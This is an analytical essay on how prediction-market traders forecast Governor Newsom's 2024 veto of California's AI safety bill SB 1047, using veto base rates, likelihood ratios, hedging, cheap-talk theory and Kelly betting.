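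SB 1047 passed both chambers easily, but its margins may have been weak evidence of whether Newsom would sign it. In September, CalMatters reported that observers thought his decisions on the AI bills might depend heavily on industry pressure. His other vetoes that year also suggest that easy passage did little to protect a bill.

The party breakdown may be more informative than the totals. In a forum discussion, *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto SB1047?*, one commenter counted seven Democrats who voted no and suspected that many of those who didn't vote were politely opposed. The commenter guessed that few bills reaching Newsom had divided his party more, but hadn't checked. If the guess is right, the final votes were partly bad news for the bill, because Newsom would offend fewer allies by vetoing a bill that some of them had declined to support.

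The title of that discussion also gives the earliest surviving estimate from after the votes, about a 50% chance that Newsom would veto the bill. Since the bill had passed and an override was out of reach, its chance of becoming law was also about 50%. The late-August price can't be worked out from that figure without knowing how likely traders thought passage was on the eve of the Assembly vote.

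## Why did traders put a veto at about even odds in early September?

The forum discussion that put the chance of a veto of SB 1047 at about 50% began with someone who thought that number was oddly high. They pointed out that Newsom vetoes about 15% of the bills that reach him and that SB 1047 hadn't seemed very controversial among California politicians. They asked the three largest holders of No shares on Manifold why the odds were so high.

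One of the three answered that 50% was far too low and put the chance at about 80%. Another trader with a No position said about 60%. The exchange took place after the final votes and, judging by the odds, before 17 September, when Polymarket's price for the bill becoming law fell from 46%.

### Starting from the veto rate

The 15% figure is about right. *California Bills* (Micheli, 2024) lists how many bills were sent to the governor and how many were vetoed each year since 1993, including the years since Newsom took office in January 2019.

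| Year | Bills sent to Newsom | Vetoed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,042 | 172 | 16.5% |
| 2020 | 428 | 56 | 13.1% |
| 2021 | 836 | 66 | 7.9% |
| 2022 | 1,166 | 169 | 14.5% |
| 2023 | 1,046 | 156 | 14.9% |
| 2024 | 1,206 | 189 | 15.7% |

Traders in early September had the data in the first five rows, which add up to 619 vetoes of 4,518 bills, or 13.7%. Jerry Brown, the governor before Newsom, vetoed between 11% and 17% of bills each year from 2011 to 2018. A governor can veto a much larger share, as Arnold Schwarzenegger did in 2008, when he vetoed 35%.

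Governors veto bills that arrive late in the year slightly more often than bills overall. Newsom vetoed about 18% of the bills he acted on after the legislature adjourned in 2024, according to CalMatters. By subtraction, he vetoed only about six of the 200 or so he had acted on earlier. SB 1047 was a late bill, so 18% is the better starting point for estimating its chance of a veto, though nobody could calculate that figure until Newsom had acted on all of that year's bills.

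Newsom's reasons for his vetoes suggest a lower starting probability. CalMatters found that he cited the budget in about 40% of them. Micheli's count was 30%, according to LAist's *Legislators could override nearly every Newsom veto. Why don’t they?* SB 1047 was a poor candidate for a budget veto, because legislators had already dropped the new state agency and CalCompute would go ahead only if a later budget paid for it. Excluding budget vetoes, Newsom's veto rate is roughly 10%.

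But Newsom could veto 15% of all bills and still veto a much higher share of the fiercely contested ones. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 bills are fiercely contested and he vetoes half of them. Vetoing 100 of the other 900, or 11%, would bring the total to 150, or 15% of all bills.

In that example, 50 of the 150 vetoed bills were fiercely contested (a third), compared with 50 of the 850 that became law (about 6%). A fierce fight is therefore about 5.7 times as common among vetoed bills. Forecasters call this the likelihood ratio, and it measures how far evidence should move an estimate. A ratio of 5.7 raises the chance of a veto from 15% to 50%. Reaching 60% takes a ratio of 8.5, and reaching 80% takes about 23, so the trader at 80% needed to believe that troubles like SB 1047's were very unusual for a bill that a governor signs.

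### Starting from Newsom's incentives

That trader argued that signing the bill would annoy the technology industry and Pelosi and gain Newsom little in return. Newsom was also thought to want the presidency, which would make national donors and party leaders matter more to him than to most state legislators. And he would take the blame alone, while few people notice how one Assembly member votes.

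Pelosi's opposition mattered a lot to this argument because it was so unusual. One participant believed she had never before spoken out against a state bill by a California Democrat, though nobody in the discussion checked. MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* offers a more personal explanation: Wiener was interested in her seat in Congress, and she reportedly wanted her daughter to have it. If that was her motive, her statement revealed less about what national Democrats thought of the bill, but Newsom would still have had to go against her to sign it. Another participant noted that she would be 88 by the next presidential election, so her goodwill might not be worth much to him by then.

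Newsom also had reasons to sign. Polls showed support for the bill, a veto could make him look soft on big technology companies, and he might have wanted more openness from AI developers. The person who started the discussion suggested that these reasons might roughly offset the reasons to veto.

The same industry had just failed to stop the bill in the legislature, which was a reason to doubt that it could secure a veto. A companion discussion, *Why didn’t industry succeed in killing SB1047 [so far]?*, opens with its author's surprise that the bill had survived, since they would have expected such opposition to kill it within its first three committees. Perhaps the industry had less power over AI legislation than people thought, which would improve the bill's chances with Newsom. Or perhaps it had more influence over national politicians than over state legislators, in which case it could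 hope to sway a governor with national ambitions. The discussion also suggests that companies may have held back because they expected to win later.

Legislators may also pass a bill despite their doubts because they expect the governor to veto it. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told LAist that legislators are "happy to let the governor be the naysayer". If so, SB 1047's passage was weak evidence that Newsom would reject the industry's objections.

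After the veto, Aaronson wrote in *Sad times for AI safety* that many observers had warned that Newsom would follow his ambitions or his strongest lobbyists. This kind of reasoning doesn't produce a specific probability. The trader at 60% described their view as basically the same as that of the other trader, even though the other trader was at 80%. The same incentives also didn't always lead Newsom to a veto. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a later bill by Wiener on the safety of the most advanced AI models. In *Scaling Laws*, Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025) discuss that bill alongside the fight over SB 1047.

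### How unusual were the Democratic no votes?

The trader at 60% also disputed that the bill was uncontroversial. This trader had counted seven Democratic "no" votes and guessed that few bills reaching Newsom had more. Voting records support the guess. CalMatters examined more than a million votes by sitting legislators since 2017 and found that Democrats vote "no" less than 1% of the time. Assembly member Jesse Gabriel had voted "yes" more than 12,000 times and "no" nine times. The two chambers had 93 Democrats, so seven "no" votes is about 7.5%, at least seven times the usual rate.

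The trader read the members who didn't vote as polite opponents too. Legislators do oppose bills this way. Bill Essayli, a Republican Assembly member, told CalMatters that not voting is "a polite 'no'". On average, Democrats fail to vote 4.5% of the time and Republicans about 12%. At those rates, about five members of an Assembly with 62 Democrats and 17 Republicans would not vote on a given bill, but 15 didn't vote on SB 1047.

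But that many missing votes may be normal for a contested bill. According to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), members passed SB 1280, a waste-management bill, by 49–16 on the same day, almost exactly SB 1047's margin. Fourteen members didn't vote on it, 13 of them Democrats. All 16 no votes came from Republicans. SB 1047 stood out because some Democrats openly voted against it.

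It's hard to say how much those votes raised the chance of a veto. Newsom was willing to veto bills that nearly every legislator had supported. Wiener's bill to license pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that handle drug claims for insurers, passed 70–0 and 38–2, and Newsom vetoed it on 28 September. Seven dissenters may therefore not have made a veto of SB 1047 much more likely.

### What Newsom had said about AI

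Traders could infer little from Newsom's record. His remarks in May were consistent with either decision. In 2023 he had signed an executive order for the state to evaluate how to use AI in its own workforce, which showed his interest in the technology but not his view of safety duties for private developers. Earlier in his governorship he had promoted a "data dividend", the idea that technology companies should share some of their earnings from personal data with the public. The participant who brought this up still considered him fairly friendly to the industry.

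Newsom had kept quiet about SB 1047 itself. The bill went through several rounds of amendments, but MultiState notes that there were no reports of him taking part in the negotiations or telling the people working on it what he thought.

A trader could have taken Newsom's silence as a weak sign that he would veto the bill. Wiener told LAist that the custom in Sacramento is to settle disagreements with the governor before a bill passes. A governor who hoped to sign SB 1047 therefore had more reason to ask for changes than one who meant to veto it. But Newsom may have been undecided, or may have wanted to hear from both sides for as long as possible, and traders couldn't have told either of these from a plan to veto.

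### Which bills was SB 1047 like?

The two approaches differed mostly in their choice of comparison class, the group of past cases a forecaster uses to set a base rate. The table gives the veto rate for the classes that can be counted. The rows for technology bills cover the bills MultiState names, excluding SB 1047.

| Class | Vetoed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All bills, 2019–2023 | 619 of 4,518 | 14% |
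| Bills Newsom acted on after the 2024 session | 183 of nearly 1,000 | 18% |
| AI and self-driving vehicle bills, 2024 | 4 of 22 | 18% |
| AI bills only, 2024 | 2 of 20 | 10% |

None of these classes has a veto rate near 50%. The AI bills are less comparable than they look, because most of the 18 that Newsom signed concerned uses of AI, such as sexual or political deepfakes, rather than how companies build their models. One does require developers to publish a summary of their training data, but that is a much lighter demand than SB 1047's safety protocols and outside audits. Both vetoes of self-driving vehicle bills favored the industry, which fits the argument from incentives, but two cases are too few to establish a rate. Most of these decisions also came after early September, so traders could not have used them then.

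Traders had no figures for the classes of bill that seem most relevant, which are contested bills and bills that major employers oppose. The person who started the discussion accepted that 15% might be too low for a bill like this, but had seen no evidence for a higher figure except the Manifold price. A trader who raised their estimate for that reason would have added no information to the market. Micheli, who lobbies in Sacramento, told CalMatters that politics affects Newsom's decision to sign or veto on only a small number of bills. That suggests that the usual veto rate is a good guide for most bills but not for the few famous ones.

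Wiener's SB 961 shows how a forecast based on Newsom's usual veto rate could be wrong. The bill would have required new cars, starting with 2030 models, to alert drivers going more than 10 miles per hour over the limit. One commenter on Manifold reasoned that it was more likely than not to become law, because it had passed and Newsom vetoes only about 15% of bills.

SB 961 also had determined opponents. SEMA, a trade association for the car-parts industry, said the bill would disrupt federal regulation of vehicle safety, according to SEMA News. The California Senate Republican Caucus asked Newsom for a veto on the last day of the session in its *Request for Veto of SB 961 (Wiener)* (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill the same weekend as SB 1047. He wrote that a federal agency already regulated vehicle safety and that California's own rules would create a patchwork, as Streetsblog California's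 *Governor Vetos Bill That Would Have Required Alert for Speeding Drivers* (2024) reports. OpenAI and Lofgren had made a similar case for leaving AI safety to Washington.

The commenter's forecast was wrong, but one veto doesn't prove the method wrong, since a well-calibrated 85% forecast fails about one time in seven. Newsom vetoed three of Wiener's bills that weekend, which would happen only about once in 300 times if each bill had an independent 15% chance of a veto. That figure is weak evidence against the method, because those bills are in the news, and in this comparison, as a result of the vetoes. A fair test would take every contested bill on Newsom's desk at the start of September and count how many he vetoed.

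Without such a count, a forecaster could justify an initial veto estimate well above 15%, perhaps 30% or 40%, for a bill with this much opposition. Pelosi's opposition and the Democratic no votes could then raise the estimate above 50%. To reach 80%, the forecaster needed much more confidence in a theory of what Newsom wanted.

### Buying No as an emotional hedge

The trader at 60% said their No position was largely an emotional hedge, a bet on the outcome they didn't want so that they would at least win something if it happened. Without that motive, they would have bet on the same side but much less.

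A supporter of the bill can rationally buy No shares even at a price above their own estimate of the chance of a veto. Suppose they think a veto is 60% likely and would upset them so much that an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to them as it would if Newsom signed. A No share pays its dollar only if the bill fails, so its expected value to them is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. A dollar they hold in cash is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 on average, because they keep it either way. They should therefore be willing to pay up to 1.2/1.6, or 75 cents, for their first No share. At 70 cents they would lose an average of 10 cents a share and still think it a good purchase, much as people buy fire insurance knowing that the insurer expects to profit.

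If a trader thinks the probability of a veto is p, and a dollar would be worth k times as much to them after a veto as it would otherwise, the most they should pay for the first No share is pk/(pk + 1 − p) dollars. When k is 1, a dollar is worth the same to them either way, and the most they should pay is p dollars.

The real trader didn't have to overpay for the hedge. At about 50 cents, a No share offered an expected profit of 10 cents to someone who believed a veto was 60% likely. Such a person had reason to bet No even without wanting a hedge, so the hedge explains only the size of the bet. The bet was also in mana, the site's play money, so the consolation for a veto would have been a better standing on the site and the small pleasure of being right.

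Supporters of a bill who hedge buy No, which pushes the market's chance of a veto above what they believe it to be, while opponents who hedge buy Yes and push it down. Supporters of SB 1047 may well have outnumbered opponents on Manifold. If so, hedging made a veto look more likely than traders thought it was. Traders who only wanted profit could have corrected this by buying Yes, but only as far as their funds and appetite for risk allowed.

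Hedging can't be the main reason for the even odds, though. Both No holders who gave estimates thought a veto more likely than the market did, so other people must have been buying enough Yes to keep the price near 50%. Traders who trusted the 15% veto rate had good reason to buy it. If traders follow a standard rule of sizing their bets to make their funds grow as fast as possible over the long run, the price settles at the average of their beliefs, weighted by how much money each has. The price can therefore be near 50% even if no trader thinks the odds are even. If half the money had belonged to people who thought a veto 15% likely and half to people who thought it 80% likely, the market would have put it at 47.5%.

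## What did Newsom's public statements tell traders, from 17 September to the veto letter?

Newsom had said little in public about SB 1047 until 17 September, 13 days before his deadline, when he discussed it at Dreamforce, Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. That day, Polymarket's price for the bill becoming law fell from 46% to 20%. Traders evidently thought he had revealed a lot, although he told a reporter the same day that he hadn't made up his mind.

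### What Newsom said at Dreamforce

Newsom spoke on stage with Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, and his comment about a "chilling effect" made headlines. *California Governor’s desk overflows with AI bills as state leads the charge* (Lazzaro, 2024) quotes it most fully. Newsom said he wanted rules that support "risk-taking, but not recklessness", but he found that hard with SB 1047 because of the outsized impact it could have and the chilling effect, "particularly in the open source community".

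He also asked which risks of AI were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He added that signing the wrong bills over a few years could seriously harm the state's competitiveness.

Some of his remarks pointed the other way. He spoke of a deep sense of responsibility to address the more extreme concerns about AI, which he said many of its strongest promoters shared, and he criticized the federal government for failing to regulate it. *Newsom signs bills to protect performers and fight deepfakes* (Lee, 2024) reports an interview that day in which he said he was undecided. He said the outcome of a bill like this depended on "who the last person was on the call" and how persuasive they were. Two technology leaders had just argued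 for and against the bill in front of him backstage.

Newsom signed five other AI bills that day. Three dealt with deceptive AI content in elections, and he signed them on stage, which he conceded was a bit of a stunt. One of the three requires large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content* (2024). The other two bills gave actors more control over digital copies of themselves. Newsom called the bills he had signed "surgical" and contrasted them with SB 1047.

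Newsom's signing of the five smaller bills was weak evidence about SB 1047. He would have signed them if he planned to sign SB 1047, and he had an extra reason to if he planned to veto it, because he could then point to a record of regulating AI. It was more informative that he contrasted SB 1047 with the kind of AI bill he liked.

Reporters disagreed about how much Newsom had revealed. The San Francisco Chronicle's story, which Government Technology republished as *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation*, presented his remarks as revealing his intentions. Fortune (2024) ran a headline the next morning that he hadn't yet decided, and Lazzaro wrote a day later that the bill's fate was still very uncertain. Wiener said at a press conference on 17 September that Newsom's general statements about balancing innovation and regulation were consistent with SB 1047.

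Lee's *Gov. Newsom signs AI-related bills regulating Hollywood actor replicas and deep fakes*, an early version of the Los Angeles Times story sent to other outlets, wrongly reported that Newsom had not addressed SB 1047 on stage. The print version, published two days later, dropped that statement. A trader who saw only the early version would have read that Newsom was undecided but missed the "chilling effect" remark.

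### Did other prices move too?

The Polymarket figures come from Zvi, who gives the day of the fall but not the hour, so other news could have contributed. Newsom's remarks are still by far the most likely cause. The other prominent SB 1047 event that day was Wiener's press conference, where the National Organization for Women, youth groups and doctors urged Newsom to sign, and that gave traders little reason to sell Yes shares.

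Manifold's prices seem to have fallen by a similar amount over a longer period. The early September forum discussion put the chance of a veto at about 50%, and by 20 September Manifold's markets implied a 23–26% chance that the bill would become law. It isn't clear how much of that fall happened on 17 September.

Manifold's smaller markets could also be slow to react. On 19 September Newsom signed three more AI bills (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs bills to crack down on sexually explicit deepfakes*, 2024). One was SB 942, which requires developers of generative AI systems to build in ways of identifying AI-made content. On 20 September Manifold still showed a 61% chance that SB 942 would become law, so anyone who had read the governor's announcement could have bought Yes at 0.61 mana for a certain payout of 1. The gap between Polymarket's 20% and the 26% on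 Zvi's Manifold market three days later therefore need not reflect a different view of Newsom.

Zvi also looked at the stock market. If investors thought SB 1047 would badly damage the AI industry, shares in companies such as Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, should have risen on 17 September as the bill's chances fell. He found no substantial movement and concluded that the bill was not much of a threat to the industry.

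This test can detect only a large effect. If the bill would have cut Nvidia's value by 4%, a 26-percentage-point fall in its chance of becoming law should have raised the share price by about 1% (0.26 × 4%). Nvidia's price often moved by two or three times that in a day. The flat prices are good evidence against the claim that SB 1047 would have crippled the industry, but they can't show whether it would have done moderate harm, or whether Polymarket's traders had interpreted Newsom's statements correctly.

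### How strong was the signal?

The price change implies a likelihood ratio for the remarks, comparing a governor who would veto the bill with one who would let it become law. The first step is to convert each price into odds by dividing the chance that the bill becomes law by the chance that it doesn't:

- before the remarks, 0.46 / 0.54 = 0.85
- after them, 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

Dividing the first by the second gives 3.4. Traders were in effect assuming that a governor who planned to veto was 3.4 times as likely to talk like this as one who planned to sign (34% versus 10%, for example). Using the final 26% in Zvi's Manifold market instead of Polymarket's 20% would lower the ratio to about 2.4.

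Traders could accept a ratio of 3.4 and still disagree about what Newsom would do. Someone who had relied on his usual veto rate and put the chance of a veto at 15% would now put it at about 38%. They would still expect the bill to become law, so a Yes share would look underpriced at 20 cents. The Manifold trader who had said 80% would move to about 93%.

In an idealized market, the price can reveal how traders read the remarks even when they disagree this much. Suppose that traders with 40% of the money think the bill has an 85% chance, and traders with the other 60% think it has a 20% chance. The money-weighted average is 46%. If both groups divide their odds by 3.4 after the remarks, their estimates fall to about 62% and 7%, and the average would be 29% if the money were still split the same way.

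But the optimists hold Yes shares, which lose value as the price drops. If everyone sizes their bets to make their money grow fastest in the long run, the optimists' share of the money falls from 40% to 24%. The weighted average is then 20%, the same as the result of applying the ratio of 3.4 to a starting price of 46%. Real traders don't follow this rule exactly, and a few large sales could have pushed the price further than the remarks justified.

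### A decision, a trial balloon or real indecision?

Whether 3.4 was a sensible ratio depends on why Newsom made the remarks. He may have already decided and accidentally revealed some of his reasoning. He may have been suggesting a veto to see who objected, which political reporters call a trial balloon. Or he may have been as undecided as he claimed. The table shows what each explanation would imply, using invented probabilities that he would make such remarks.

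| Explanation | If he would veto | If he would sign | Likelihood ratio | Price, starting from 46% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision already made | 60% | 6% | 10 | 8% |
| Trial balloon | 50% | 50% | 1 | 46% |
| Undecided but leaning | 40% | 20% | 2 | 30% |

A trader who was unsure which explanation was right should have averaged the three prices, weighting each by how likely its explanation seemed. Weights of 55% on a decision already made, 15% on a trial balloon and 30% on indecision give 20%, the price Polymarket reached. The fall suggests that few traders put much weight on the trial balloon. It doesn't show that they thought Newsom had decided, because other weights and probabilities would give the same price.

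Newsom publicly repeated the main argument of the bill's opponents, which is evidence that he had already decided to veto it. If he had planned to sign, he could have said instead that the amendments protected open-source developers. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who had predicted a veto in August, thought the remarks made a veto obvious. Newsom's claim to be undecided is weak evidence against this, because even if he had decided on a veto, he would have wanted to avoid two weeks of complaints from the bill's supporters.

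If the remarks were a trial balloon, traders should have paid more attention to the reaction than to the remarks. A governor floats an idea because he is considering it, so the remarks would put the ratio somewhat above 1. Each protest from a group he cared about should then have raised the price again, and silence should have lowered it.

Traders who believed Newsom was truly undecided also had a reason to expect a veto. The political scientist Thad Kousser told KQED after the veto that few people in Sacramento could predict how SB 1047 would affect the AI industry. With so many in the industry calling the bill dangerous, he suggested, an unsure governor might consider a veto safer. This reason wasn't overwhelming, though, because the bill would have become law if Newsom had failed to decide by the deadline.

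Almost nobody can have taken Newsom's comment about the last caller literally. If the decision had depended on who called last, and each side had been equally likely to make that call, the price should have risen from 46% to 50%.

### When words that cost nothing are informative

Economists call statements like these cheap talk, meaning that they carry no direct penalty and don't commit the speaker to anything. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). One person knows something another needs to know and can say anything about it. If their interests match exactly, the speaker has no reason to mislead. If their interests differ a little, the listener can believe him about broad categories, such as "high" or "low", but not about exact figures, which he would be tempted to distort. If they differ a lot, the listener should ignore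 him.

Newsom presumably didn't care what prediction market traders thought. His remarks were meant for the technology industry, the bill's supporters and voters, so their value to traders depended on whether he had a reason to mislead those audiences.

Newsom was speaking at an industry event, and a governor who planned to sign the bill might well have sympathized with the industry's worries to make the decision easier for it to accept. His remarks were therefore less informative than the same words would have been at, say, a labor convention. But if he had then signed, opponents would have quoted the remarks against his own law for as long as they fought it. A governor who planned to veto the bill didn't face that risk, so he was more likely to talk about a chilling effect.

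A politician may also threaten a veto only to win concessions. In *Veto Threats* (1989), Steven Matthews treated such threats as cheap talk in a bargain between a legislature that proposes a bill and a president who can reject it. The legislature doesn't know what the president will accept, and the president can speak before it makes its proposal. Talk can lead to at most two proposals, the legislature's favorite version or a compromise. The threat is believable because a president who likes the legislature's favorite version would do worse by threatening a veto, since he would get the compromise instead.

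A veto threat can win amendments only while the legislature can still change the bill. The Assembly last amended SB 1047 on 22 August, almost four weeks before Dreamforce, so Newsom could not have been seeking changes to it. His criticism was therefore a better guide to his intentions in September than the same words would have been in July, when he might have been bargaining.

Newsom could still have been bargaining over the next bill. He told the Los Angeles Times that whatever happened to SB 1047, it would not be "the last word". That comment makes more sense as preparation for a veto than for a signature, because supporters of a vetoed bill would need to hear that they will have another chance. But opponents of a new law might also want to hear it if they hoped to weaken the law later.

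### The last twelve days

Both sides lobbied Newsom's office heavily in September, according to KQED. Supporters counted more than 4,000 calls to the office that month. Hollywood figures also asked Newsom in a letter to sign the bill. They included the actor Mark Hamill, the director J.J. Abrams, and members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, such as its president, Fran Drescher.

On 17 September, Newsom appeared in a video with Drescher to announce the two laws protecting performers. Those laws gave the union much of what it wanted from him on AI, so he could then veto SB 1047 and still claim to have looked after actors. Their joint appearance may nonetheless have made Drescher's involvement look like good news for the bill.

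A poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found that 62% of respondents supported SB 1047 and 25% opposed it. Critics had complained that the wording of the institute's earlier polls favored the bill, so this time it wrote the question with Ball and randomized the order of the arguments for and against. Supporters led by 37 points, compared with 39 in the earlier poll. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported the bill.

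The poll strengthened the case that the bill was popular, but traders already knew the rough numbers. Critics had a better objection than the poll's wording, and Zvi accepts that objection, which was that most voters hadn't thought about the issue and didn't much care. A governor risks little by vetoing a popular bill if few people will remember it when they vote.

The last known price before the veto is from Manifold on 20 September, and it implied that a veto was still about three times as likely as the bill becoming law. After the veto, the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) repeated Newsom's remark about the last caller and dated it to "days before" his decision. This was the same remark quoted on 17 September, not a later hint that traders missed.

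Newsom vetoed the bill on Sunday, 29 September. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported the veto at 6:26 p.m. Eastern time (3:26 p.m. in California). One commenter on Manifold believed that the Wall Street Journal had reported it first, and suspected that somebody close to Newsom had leaked the news. According to the Journal's subheading, Newsom wanted "more encompassing rules" than the bill contained.

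Ball thought Newsom had probably timed the veto for a San Francisco 49ers football game, when the fewest people would notice. Samuel Hammond, the policy analyst who had praised the amended bill, teased Ball for calling others cynical while suspecting this himself. The announcement from the Office of the Governor of California (2024) was mainly about new AI initiatives, with the veto further down.

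After news of the veto, Polymarket's Yes shares fell to about 0.2 cents. If they had still cost 20 cents that morning, the odds fell from 0.25 to about 0.002, which means traders treated the report as roughly 125 times more likely if Newsom had vetoed the bill than if he hadn't. The figure for his remarks on 17 September was 3.4 times. On that assumption, the price fell by fewer cents than it had on 17 September, because a price that is already low can't fall much further, however strong the evidence.

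### The reasons in the veto letter

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave the state Senate three main objections. The first was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so, and that a law that left them out could give the public "a false sense of security".

His second objection was that the bill's requirements didn't depend on whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He said the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

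The third was that regulation should be based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing. Newsom praised the federal AI Safety Institute for writing guidance against "demonstrable risks to public safety" and listed his administration's work on threats to power, water and other infrastructure.

He also agreed with much of the case for the bill. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe to act, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe consequences. He rejected OpenAI and Representative Zoe Lofgren's argument that a state should leave these risks to the federal government. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. Yet he had just vetoed Wiener's bill on speeding alerts by arguing that the state should leave that issue to the federal government.

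When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that three academics, Fei-Fei Li, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, would help the state develop safeguards. Li had campaigned against the bill. One Manifold commenter thought Newsom had picked her to satisfy the industry, Cuéllar to satisfy the policy world and Chayes to satisfy California's universities.

### Did Newsom mean what he wrote?

Many of the bill's supporters did not believe that the objection about small models was Newsom's real reason. The journalist Kelsey Piper asked whether anyone in California thought he had really vetoed SB 1047 for not being comprehensive enough. She said there were good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, such as sparing start-ups, and that he had given in to lobbyists. Zvi agreed that a broader bill would have been even more likely to be vetoed. He suspected that the veto came from some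 mix of worry about the industry, successful lobbying and presidential ambition.

They had some evidence. Wiener told KQED that the governor's office hadn't engaged with his office while the bill went through the legislature. Michael Cohen, another critic whom Zvi quotes, pointed out that Newsom could have contacted Wiener at any time to say that the bill didn't go far enough. That would have been the natural thing to do if small models were his main worry. Newsom also hadn't mentioned the problem in the Dreamforce remarks that reporters quoted, in which he worried that the bill would deter people from developing open-source AI.

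Piper's explanation is harder to establish. Technology executives were among Newsom's most generous donors, and he had been friendly with the industry throughout his career. But the Los Angeles Times also lists decisions he made against the industry. In the same month he signed a bill limiting "addictive" social media feeds for children, which Chamber of Progress, another opponent of SB 1047, had fought. Newsom didn't always do as the industry asked, though lobbying may still have decided this veto.

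On Manifold, two commenters argued over whether Newsom wanted a stronger bill or a weaker one. One read his complaint about small models as a call for more regulation, while the other read his complaint about basic functions as a call for less. They eventually agreed that he had asked for rules that covered more sizes of model but fewer uses.

Those two demands are compatible, though some of the mockery implied otherwise. A law could regulate a small model that helps to run an electrical grid and leave alone a large one that answers customers' questions. But the letter is in tension with Newsom's earlier worry about a chilling effect, because rules based on use could have imposed new duties on many small developers whom SB 1047 exempted. Nancy Pelosi thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", apparently overlooking his objection to the exemption for smaller models.

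Zvi also objected that regulating uses wouldn't prevent the catastrophes that SB 1047 was about. Once a developer has released a general-purpose model for anyone to download, the state has little control over the many things people can do with it. Only the developer can take precautions before that point. He denied that the bill restricted basic functions, because it dealt with whether a model was safe to release, regardless of how people then used it. Newsom's claim about small models has some technical support, however. In a comment that Zvi quotes, Ashwinee Panda noted that developers were learning to transfer the abilities of large models to small ones.

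Ball was the only person Zvi found who took at least some of the letter at face value. He treated Newsom's preference for regulating how AI is used as a real plan, and it alarmed him even though he had opposed SB 1047. California already required would-be government contractors to document all their uses of generative AI, and Ball feared that everyone would face the same paperwork. Hammond thought opponents of the bill would regret rejecting a narrow law when the alternative was one that covered every model. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark welcomed what he described as Newsom's agreement that safety policies were needed, and Zvi considered Clark's response good diplomacy.

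Comparing the veto letter with Newsom's earlier remarks at Dreamforce is one way to judge which of his reasons were sincere. He had to justify his decision in the letter, so he had a motive to pick whichever reasons sounded best. He was under less pressure to do that at Dreamforce, so a reason he gave both times is less likely to be one he found after deciding.

| Subject | At Dreamforce, 17 September | In the veto letter, 29 September |
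|---|---|---|
| Known and speculative risks | Asked which risks were demonstrable and which hypothetical | Asked for rules based on evidence and science |
| California's lead in AI | Did not want to lose the state's dominance | Noted that the state has 32 of the 50 leading AI companies |
| Narrower AI bills | Praised "surgical" ones | Praised those addressing "specific, known risks" |
| Washington's role | Criticized federal inaction | Defended the state's right to act |
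| Open-source developers | Feared a chilling effect | Did not mention them, but warned of harm to innovation |
| Small models | No reported comment | Objected that the bill left them out |

A trader who took Newsom's 17 September remarks seriously would have predicted the veto and a good part of the reasoning behind it. Newsom had already demanded evidence, favored narrow bills and shown pride in California's AI companies. He had also shown impatience with the federal government, which should have made a trader doubt that he would use OpenAI's argument for leaving the matter to Congress.

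From Newsom's talk of a chilling effect, the same trader would have expected his first objection to be that the bill was too strict on open-source developers. Instead, he first objected in the veto letter that the bill did not cover smaller models. The mistake would not have affected anyone's profit, because the markets paid out on the veto, whatever his reasons.

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's less strict successor to SB 1047, a year to the day after the veto, according to SiliconANGLE's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs landmark AI safety bill into law* (2025). The Hill reports that this time he had hinted at his support a week earlier.

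## Should traders have seen the veto coming?

Dean Ball thought traders should have seen the veto coming. Afterward, he wrote that the prediction markets had been "low-iq throughout, maybe not enough trading", and that the outcome was obvious to anyone paying attention after Newsom's "chilling effect" remark. Zvi responded to claims like this by asking why the people who knew a veto was coming hadn't taken the "Free Money". After the remark, a No share cost about 80 cents on Polymarket and would pay a dollar if Newsom vetoed the bill.

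In August, Ball predicted a veto, but others called it predictable only after it happened. Aaronson, who supported the bill, wrote that the veto was no huge shock, and Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* called it "depressingly predictable". The outcome looked less certain beforehand, when reports including *California’s AI Safety Bill faces political obstacles* (2024) still described Newsom as undecided.

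Aaronson claimed only that Newsom had given clear signs that he was likely to veto the bill. A price of 80 cents for No already implied that, so Ball's criticism of the market after 17 September concerns the difference between an 80% chance of a veto and perhaps a 95% chance. His word "throughout" makes the criticism more serious, because it also covers the weeks when prices implied about even odds of a veto.

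### What a confident trader could have earned

A No share bought for 80 cents on 17 September gained 25% in 12 days. Someone who was 95% sure of a veto would have valued the share at 95 cents, for an expected profit of 15 cents, or about 19%.

The usual guide to how much such a person should bet is the Kelly stake, the fraction of their wealth that makes it grow fastest over a long run of similar bets. If a share costs p and pays 1 with probability q, the Kelly stake is (q − p)/(1 − p), which here is 0.15/0.20, or 75%. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) derives the demand of traders who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, from which the same formula follows. The table shows the Kelly stake for several levels of confidence at the prices just before and just after Newsom's remarks.

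| Belief in a veto | Expected return at 54 cents | Kelly stake at 54 cents | Expected return at 80 cents | Kelly stake at 80 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 11% | 13% | None | No bet on No |
| 80% | 48% | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 67% | 78% | 13% | 50% |
| 95% | 76% | 89% | 19% | 75% |

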